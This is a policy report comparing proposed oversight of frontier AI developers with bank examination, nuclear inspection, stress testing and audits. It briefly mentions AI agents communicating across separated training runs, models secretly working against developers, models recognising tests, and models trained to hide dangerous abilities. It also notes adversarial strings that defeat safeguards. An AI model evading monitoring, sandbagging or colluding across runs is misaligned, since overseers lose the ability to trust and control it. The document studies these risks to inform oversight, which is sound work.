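The agencies, however, began to relax supervision in 2025 and continued to do so in 2026. In October 2025, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to limit matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent.

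Supporters of the change argue that SVB's examiners missed an obvious danger in its accounts because they were too busy with its processes. Banks have also long complained of unpredictable demands that have little to do with safety. Tarullo, who expects the cuts to weaken supervision, agrees that officials should not dictate how a bank organises its management.

Michael Barr, who had Bowman's job when SVB failed, objects that bad management often shows up before losses do. By the time the harm is clearly material, a bank may have only days left. SVB's lack of a chief risk officer was a warning, even though it caused no losses at first.

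Both sides can cite SVB, because its examiners focused too much on procedures and were also slow to act on what they found. Examining fewer subjects could help with the first problem, but having fewer staff may make the second worse. The narrower approach would suit AI badly. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts, but the first sign of danger at an AI company may be a faulty procedure, such as monitoring that misses some copies of a model.

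### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines product regulation with a permanent presence on site. It licenses each reactor and also stations inspectors at the plant. It first posted these resident inspectors in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, watch the operators at work and read fault records. The NRC limits how many years they can spend at one site so that they do not become too close to its staff.

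Unlike bank examiners, these inspectors work largely in public. The NRC publishes their reports and grades safety findings by colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most. It can be more open than bank supervisors because it doesn't have to worry that bad news will cause a bank run.

Inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Congress's auditors later found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. Nuclear inspectors can at least study decades of accident reports, which AI inspectors do not have.

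### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills would have the law forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. Officials would start with regular reports from each developer on its activities, safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information and sit in on internal meetings. They would also learn about models that a company was using internally but had not announced. At first, they might mainly spread good safety practices between companies. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

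He argues that this approach suits a technology whose worst risks are still speculative. Detailed rules written now could burden companies without making anyone safer, while supervision would let officials learn first and tighten their demands later.

Banking history supports his idea of giving officials a range of penalties. In the nineteenth century, the OCC could do little to a reckless national bank except close it. Closure might deprive a town of credit, so the OCC often held back even when a bank had broken the law. Congress gave it the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and wider powers to impose fines in 1978. An AI supervisor that could only revoke a licence might be just as reluctant to act.

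The same history suggests a limit to supervision without rules. According to Tarullo, examiners' decisions about individual banks in the 1960s effectively determined how much risk the country accepted in return for more lending. Public rules on capital now settle much of that. AI has no equivalent rules, so its supervisors would have to decide case by case, and mostly in private, how much danger is acceptable.

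Wills admits that supervision has several dangers, of which capture is probably the most serious. Even without bribes, an examiner who relies on a bank's staff to explain its products may start to see things their way, and may hope to work there one day. In 2009, David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its president's request. He found that examiners deferred to bankers and were afraid to speak up. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

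Banking has partial remedies. The OCC rotates the examiners in charge of large banks, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. GAO wants the FDIC to rotate its large-bank case managers too, but the FDIC disagrees. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are few frontier developers and few people who understand their systems. Pay is a bigger problem. Some AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year, so a supervisor on good terms with a developer could get a job there that pays more than a whole career in government. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract talented people. They probably will attract some, but those people will still know they could earn more elsewhere.

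Supervisors may also gradually extend their work beyond the risks that justified it. American bank examiners used to assess "reputational risk", and critics accused them of using it to push banks away from lawful but unpopular customers. The agencies began dropping the category in 2025. Wills would limit AI supervisors to the most serious risks, but a government could be tempted to use their access to influence what a model says about politics.

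Leaks are another danger, since hackers and foreign governments would have a new place to look for a developer's secrets. Officials could reduce this risk by inspecting sensitive material on the developer's own computers instead of taking copies. Arbitrary decisions are harder to prevent. The unpublished order against Fable showed that outsiders cannot tell caution from hostility when officials keep their reasons secret. A supervisor could at least give the company written reasons and let it appeal to someone outside the supervisory team.

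Wills does not think any of these dangers outweighs the benefits. Several involve supervisors doing too much, but the banking record suggests that doing too little is at least as likely. Tarullo thinks politics is one of the main reasons. In good times, almost everyone wants more lending, and few people worry about a crisis that may be years away. In 2006, supervisors proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

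AI supervisors would face similar pressure from customers and investors who want better models, and from politicians who fear losing to China. Greater presidential control over agencies could make that pressure more direct. But many voters and campaign groups already worry about AI, so a strict supervisor might have more allies than a bank examiner does in a boom.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

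In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervision as a precedent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. In October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, started work in Anthropic's offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

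OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced in November, are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions.
- METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
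- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

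The table compares both arrangements with bank examination:

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All records and staff, by law | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as unfinished models, source code and monitoring records |
| Scope | The whole bank | Anthropic's models and safety practices | One agreed subject or a few for each assessor |
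| Publication | Ratings and findings secret, most formal orders public | METR publishes its results | Assessors publish findings, after time for OpenAI to fix problems |
| Redaction | The agency decides what to release | Anthropic can remove some sensitive material | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material |
| Power to compel | Orders, fines, removal of managers | None | None |

The terms on redaction matter because a company could use redactions to hide the evidence for an awkward conclusion. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars the company from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the evaluator's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. If OpenAI removed something important, readers would at least know the evidence was incomplete.

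Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. By contrast, a bank examiner who hears something worrying can demand the documents and question the manager under oath. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

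OpenAI also influences what the assessors examine. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying, but its assessment would not cover a problem in a different run. This limitation is serious because, over the summer, agents communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company had published its preferred areas and principles for outside assessment two months before the pilot began. Bank examiners discuss their plans with a bank, but they do not need its consent to open a new line of inquiry.

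Independence is a problem at both companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that some of those employees also use. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants might disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. The last objection is the strongest, because better staffing or stricter conflict rules would not solve it. Expelling METR after a critical report would damage Anthropic's reputation, but Anthropic could end the arrangement quietly at a convenient moment. At OpenAI, Goodfire's role looks closer to that of a contractor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but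 Goodfire declined.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not send them away. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the evaluators' findings secret, as in bank supervision, or make them public, as in nuclear inspection. The best approach for AI might be to publish conclusions promptly but withhold technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor.

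Unlike the private evaluators, a bank examiner has a legal right to stay and the backing of an agency that can punish the bank for lying or refusing to change. Examiners also have a much wider choice of what to investigate, and supervisors can compare a bank with its competitors. METR now works inside two leading AI companies and could begin to make similar comparisons, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow. However, the private evaluators probably know more about frontier models than most officials do, and they can tell the public what they find while there is still time to act on it, whereas SVB's customers could not read any of the 31 findings until the bank had failed.

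## Stress tests, model validation and safety buffers

Bank supervisors use stress tests as well as examiners' judgement. Each year, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result normally determines how much capital the bank must hold. AI developers' tests for dangerous abilities look similar, since they are also meant to identify what could go wrong in advance.

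### Turning an imaginary recession into a requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. If its assets are worth $100 and it owes depositors and other lenders $92, it can lose up to $8 and still repay everyone. Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which an ordinary business loan counts in full but a safe government bond counts for little or nothing. The main minimum requires common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, to be at least 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

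American officials first ran a stress test across the big banks in 2009, when investors no longer believed what the banks said about their mortgage losses. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that officials tested 19 institutions and told 10 of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine found private investors within six months. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, thinks the published results and the government's readiness to supply capital both helped restore confidence.

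Each test now starts with a scenario. The 2026 scenario for 32 banks was a recession in which unemployment reached 10 per cent, house prices fell by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fell by about 39 per cent, according to Particle.news' *Fed Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Scenarios, Freezes Capital Buffers Until 2027*. Fed staff feed the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 statistical models, which project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that staff assume the bank's balance sheet stays the same size, because otherwise a bank could "shrink to health" on paper by refusing to lend during the recession.

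The Fed then takes the lowest capital ratio in the nine quarters. The fall from the starting ratio to that point, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes the bank's stress capital buffer, which can't be less than 2.5 per cent. Here is an invented bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets:

| Step | Billions of dollars | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 120 | 12.0% |
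| Losses on loans and trading | −70 | −7.0% |
| Income during the recession | +25 | +2.5% |
| Capital at the lowest point | 75 | 7.5% |
| Fall from start to lowest point | 45 | 4.5% |
| Planned dividends for a year | 5 | 0.5% |
| Stress capital buffer (fall plus dividends) | 50 | 5.0% |
| Total requirement (4.5% minimum plus buffer) | 95 | 9.5% |

The 4.5-point fall matches the 4.5 per cent minimum only by coincidence. A bank that entered this recession with 9.5 per cent, lost 4.5 points and paid its dividends would finish at the minimum. The bank in this example has $25 billion to spare, though a global systemically important bank would also have to meet its surcharge. A bank that uses part of its buffer can stay open, but the rules restrict its dividends and bonuses until it recovers.

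### Should banks see the test in advance?

The Fed used to publish only a general description of its models, and it chose each year's scenario without inviting comments. In December 2024, banking associations sued, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models and scenarios that determine a legal requirement. The Fed promised changes that month and published the models' equations in October 2025.

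The Federal Reserve made the new system permanent in September 2026 by a vote of six to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). Each year, the Fed will invite comments on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. It will also average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*), the averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in the requirements by about half. Averaging also makes the buffer respond more slowly to new results. If the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio jumps from 3 points to 5, its buffer at first reflects a fall of only 4.

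The Fed left the existing buffers in place while it collected comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that these buffers were out of date. The June 2026 test produced the smallest overall fall in capital since the Fed redesigned the system in 2020, but it did not change capital requirements (Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*).

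One argument for publishing the models is fairness. Michelle Bowman of the Fed complained of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Publication also lets academics and investors find mistakes, and lets a bank work out how much extra capital a new line of business would require.

Barr compares publication to handing out exam questions in advance. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts at prices they could not afford. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but a bank that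 knows the exact equations can look for many more such opportunities.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that banks will complain about models that overstate their losses but not about those that understate them, so public comments will tend to push requirements down. He calculated that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion, or roughly one percentage point, in the 2024 or 2025 test. For the invented bank above, a result one point better would cut the buffer from 5 to 4 per cent and free $10 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of the increase in projected capital, but Barr doubted the offset would last because the model relies partly on the industry's own estimates.

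Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, are a worrying precedent. Before 2008, their regulator tested them with a model whose details it had published in a regulation. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had left the model's statistical estimates unchanged for years while mortgage lending became riskier. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. Publication was not the whole problem, since the regulator could have updated its estimates, but a model written into a regulation is slow to change.

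Barr would stop using the tests to set each bank's buffer. Banks would face higher fixed capital requirements instead. The Fed could keep its scenarios secret and use the results to guide supervision. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, told Banking Dive that the plan would abandon the Fed's commitment to transparency. The plan would weaken the banks' legal argument, since a poor result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement. It would also make requirements less specific to each bank.

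AI testers face the same choice. Once they publish their questions, the answers can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, though the leading models showed little difference. In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would want a low score, so it might train the model to refuse the published questions while leaving the ability intact. Questions about biological weapons could also be dangerous to publish.

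An AI regulator could publish its standard but keep the test questions secret and have testers write new ones for each model. Developers would still know which abilities matter, how testers score them and what result triggers a duty. A developer that disputed its result could appeal to independent experts allowed to see everything. This would give companies much of the fairness that the banks wanted, and more than Anthropic had when the government restricted Fable. Changing the test should also be easier than in banking, because testers can write new questions of the same kind more readily than the Fed can rebuild 21 models. New questions would not help with a model that can recognise when it is being tested, whatever the questions are.

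### Checking the models that banks use

Banks also rely on thousands of models of their own, for example to price loans or detect fraud. A model here means a statistical or financial method for producing estimates, whether or not it involves AI. In 2011 guidance, the Fed and the OCC told banks to keep an inventory of their models and have each one validated by people who had not built it and did not stand to gain from it. These reviewers check the theory and data behind a model and compare its predictions with what happens. They also need enough authority to make the bank fix or abandon the model.

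One common model estimates value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank puts this figure at $100 million with 95 per cent confidence, its losses should exceed $100 million on about 5 per cent of days, or 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 40 days, the model is almost certainly wrong.

This checking failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, in the "London Whale" case. Traders in the bank's London office had built up huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In January, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit on value at risk. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then switched to a new model that cut the portfolio's estimated value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, which allowed the traders to keep adding to their positions.

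JPMorgan's own investigation found that the employee who developed the new model had never built a value-at-risk model. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying data by hand, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct calculation was 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 per cent. The spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 per cent, which made markets look half as volatile as they were. The bank's reviewers had approved the model without enough testing against past results.

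JPMorgan had other warnings. Its London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*. In February, another measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, and a senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage" (American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators*). The actual loss was $6.2 billion, according to a Senate investigation reported by the Los Angeles Times (2013). Dawn reports that the bank had told the OCC about the broken limits and the change of model, and that the OCC raised no concerns at the time. JPMorgan went back to its old model after the losses emerged.

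An AI developer could make the same mistake by changing a test, or the score that counts as dangerous, when a model is about to fail. Sometimes the change will be justified, because AI tests become outdated. The developer could run the old and new versions side by side for a while and have someone outside the product team approve the switch. It could also tell its overseer about any change that turns a fail into a pass. The OCC's silence in 2012 shows that the overseer would need staff who could recognise a suspicious change.

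On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers validation, monitoring and clear responsibilities, but the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that other AI models remain covered. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but KPMG notes that they may still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or broken laws.

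The agencies plan to ask the public about banks' use of generative AI and agents. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that AI now comes up in every routine examination. Examiners ask what limits a bank has placed on its systems, who can shut them down, and how it would manage without a supplier whose system was compromised. Examiners do review these systems, then, but the exclusion means that after 15 years of supervising model validation, the agencies have no agreed method for the kind of AI that frontier developers build.

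### Why AI has no capital ratio

A bank can suffer many kinds of loss, but all of them reduce its capital, so the Fed can add a mortgage loss to a trading loss and subtract the total from the bank's $120 billion. An AI overseer has no comparable way to combine a model's score on a virology exam, its success in breaking into a simulated network and how often it deceives testers. The overseer could calculate a weighted average, but the result would mostly reflect the choice of weights.

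Capital is only an indirect measure of a bank's risk of failure, but it is also money that can absorb losses. If a bank holds $20 billion of capital because the Fed prepared for a property crash, and it loses $20 billion to fraud instead, the capital can cover that loss. A good result on an AI safety test, however, gives no protection against a danger the testers overlooked. A developer could hold money in reserve, but money can't reverse a mass killing or a lasting loss of human control.

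The closest substitutes for capital are therefore things that give people time to act, or ways to stop a harm from spreading.

### Stopping short of the danger level

A developer can require stronger safeguards well before a model develops abilities considered dangerous. Anthropic's first safety framework, published in 2023, planned new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing. The company aimed to set its warning level low enough that effective compute would have to grow sixfold beyond it before the dangerous ability appeared. Because this gap was larger than the interval between tests, a model should not have been able to cross it unnoticed.

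Suppose that experts consider a model dangerous if it scores 60 out of 100 on some test. The score might be 4 points too low by chance. Users might get another 10 points out of the model with better instructions and tools, and further training might add 9 before the next test. The developer should then act at:

60 − (4 + 10 + 9) = 37

The calculation resembles a stress capital buffer, because each allowance is an estimate of how far things could deteriorate. But the Fed can base its estimates on past recessions, while AI developers have only a few years of records from models that were quite different. An allowance based on computing power could also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, which can be substantial, judging by Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet. The 60 is the hardest number to justify, because nobody can observe how many catastrophes occur at each score.

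A margin also gives no further protection once a model exceeds it. A developer whose model reaches 37 before its safeguards are ready must pause or break its own rule, and a wide margin will sometimes make it pause unnecessarily. Margins are still worth having because a developer that sets one must decide in advance what it will do and how much warning it needs.

### Plans for shutting systems down

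Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the bank could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue or a wider crisis. A plan identifies the services that must continue, such as payments, and the staff, contracts and money needed to keep them going. The Fed and the FDIC review the plans and can impose restrictions on a bank that does not fix an inadequate plan. In 2016, they rejected the plans of five of the eight most important American banks. They were still commenting on plans in September 2026, when they published letters to 15 banks.

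Writing the plans has made banks simplify their structures, but officials may hesitate to use a plan in a real crisis. Switzerland had a plan for Credit Suisse's failure, but when the bank nearly collapsed in March 2023, the government instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS. Officials feared that following the plan could make the panic worse.

For an AI developer, a similar plan would list where copies of each model run, what accounts and networks they can reach, and who has the authority to stop them at any hour. It would also cover how to preserve records for investigators, how customers such as hospitals would cope with a shutdown, and who would guard the weights if the company went bankrupt.

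When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, it showed that a developer can quickly cut off all its customers. Shutting down internal agents may be harder. An off switch would have been little use to OpenAI's engineers this summer until they understood what the company's agents were doing. Developers could run surprise drills in which staff have to find and stop every copy of a misbehaving agent, then report to an overseer how long it took. A shutdown plan of this kind is probably the most useful idea to borrow from bank capital rules, because it does not depend on measuring danger precisely. It can't help once a model's weights have been stolen or published.

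### Warning signs across the whole industry

A bank can look safe when examined alone and still fail because many others made the same bet. The Fed's stress test largely omits this risk. Barr notes that it leaves out how trouble at several large banks would spread, and that officials have used cautious assumptions to compensate. Since 2008, regulators have paid more attention to risks across the financial system, an approach called macroprudential regulation.

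*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper, applies this approach to the models that AI developers use internally. Under its proposal, developers would report new dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of specialists who could prepare defences. Three measures would determine how strong a developer's safeguards must be: "Effective Compute-at-Risk", "Cumulative Red-Team Hours" (time spent trying to make a model misbehave) and an "Alignment Robustness Score". Faster growth in abilities would automatically trigger stricter controls, much as riskier assets increase the capital a bank must hold.

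AI developers use similar training methods, and their models share weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of small open models also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A developer that discovers such a method may have no way of knowing that competitors have already seen it. The clearinghouse could match their reports without a common measure of danger, though the information it held would be very sensitive.

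The automatic controls are harder to defend. Unlike capital, 10,000 hours of testing can't absorb a loss, and a company could accumulate hours by hiring unskilled testers. A robustness score would have all the problems of the tests it was based on. Barr also sees a danger of "model monoculture" in the new bank stress tests. If banks all manage their risks with the Fed's published models, they may neglect the same dangers and crowd into the same assets. Similarly, AI developers that all trained for one official score could end up with the same blind spots, and the score would then add to the correlated risk it was supposed to reveal.

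## Independent audits of company safety claims

Six AI companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Accountants have been checking companies' books for well over a century, and have had to settle many questions that AI companies now face, including what an auditor should check and who should pay.

### How a financial audit works

When a company's managers prepare and publish its accounts, they make many separate claims, such as that the goods in the warehouse exist and that the accounts include all the company's debts. An auditor tests these claims against written criteria, which in the United States are generally accepted accounting principles, a detailed set of rules from a private standards board. Without written criteria, an auditor could say only whether the accounts seemed reasonable.

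The auditor collects evidence for each important claim, perhaps by counting goods or tracing a sample of invoices back to deliveries. Evidence from outside the company is usually the most reliable. Wirecard, a German payments company, said it had about €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts, and for years its auditor, EY, relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. In June 2020, two banks in the Philippines said that documents supposedly showing the money were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. An auditor who read an AI developer's summary of its monitoring records, instead of the records, would take a similar risk.

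Financial auditors look only for material mistakes, meaning those that could change a reasonable investor's decision. A common starting point is 5 per cent of profit before tax, so an error of $10 million would be material for a company that earns $200 million. A smaller error can also be material, for example if it turns a loss into a profit. Safety claims have no comparable threshold. If a developer says it monitors all its AI agents but misses 2 per cent of their actions, the importance of the gap depends on what those actions were.

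Auditors decide how much testing to do with a simple model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also fail. Suppose that the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent, that inherent risk is 50 per cent and that control risk is 40 per cent:

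detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 25 per cent

If the company's checks were useless, control risk would be 100 per cent and the auditor could accept a detection risk of only 10 per cent, which would require much more testing. In practice, auditors often just rate the risks as high, medium or low. An auditor of safeguards against biological weapons would want an audit risk far below 5 per cent, but would have little past experience to help estimate any of the three terms.

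At the end of an audit, the auditor can give a clean opinion, stating that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The auditor can also object to part of the accounts, reject them as a whole, or decline to give an opinion for lack of evidence. Even a clean opinion offers only "reasonable assurance" and does not mean the company is well run.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy company, hid debts and inflated its profits by trading with partnerships that its finance chief had set up. Accounting rules let a company keep some partnerships of this kind off its books if outside investors supplied at least 3 per cent of the capital and other conditions were met. One of Enron's most important partnerships fell short of that threshold. In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and it went bankrupt the next month.

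Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work. One of Andersen's accounting experts had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. After the scandal broke, Andersen staff shredded documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then the firm had collapsed.

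Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another Andersen client, WorldCom, admitted to a fraud even larger than Enron's. The Act changed several things at once:

- **Executive certification.** The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.
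- **Internal controls.** Managers must assess the checks that are supposed to prevent errors, and at larger companies the auditor must test those checks too.
- **Consulting.** An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial software or run its internal audit.
- **Appointment.** A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the managers whose work is under examination no longer choose the examiner.
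- **Inspection.** A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

Personal certification has not made convictions easy. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the new provision, was acquitted in 2005 although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. But certification does give executives a reason to ask their staff awkward questions before signing. The rule on internal controls may be the most useful one for AI, because testing a company's controls can show whether it would notice a problem in the next version of a model, whereas testing a model covers only one version at one time.

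Andersen's collapse also left only four very large accounting firms. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another large firm. AI has even fewer experienced assessors, so a regulator might hesitate to disqualify one for poor work.

### Inspecting the auditors

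PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often because they look risky, and examine the evidence behind the most difficult parts. They record a serious deficiency, which the board lists in Part I.A of its reports, when the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion at the time it signed. The accounts may still have been correct. For the 2025 round, inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

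| Audit firms | Audits with a serious deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| The six US firms in global networks, including those four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

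These are large improvements for a single year. Auditors may have become more careful, but inspectors may also have chosen easier cases or become less strict. The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said that staff were still trying to identify the causes. Even after the improvement, inspectors found that almost a quarter of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence. Financial auditing has detailed standards and more than 20 years of experience under Sarbanes-Oxley, so there is little reason to expect the first AI audits to do better.

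Audit firms can also deceive their inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the PCAOB. KPMG partners then went back over their work on some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the plan did not survive in the Senate. The board is still writing standards. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the board revised its plans in October after asking the public to comment on them for the first time. A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December, according to *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026).

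Sarbanes-Oxley left one conflict of interest in place, since the company still pays its auditor. Three former heads of the SEC wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress required only that the audit firm change the partner in charge every five years.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when the company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly emissions audit. An audit team visits three times a year, samples air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

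Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples. The regulator barely looked at the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

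- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

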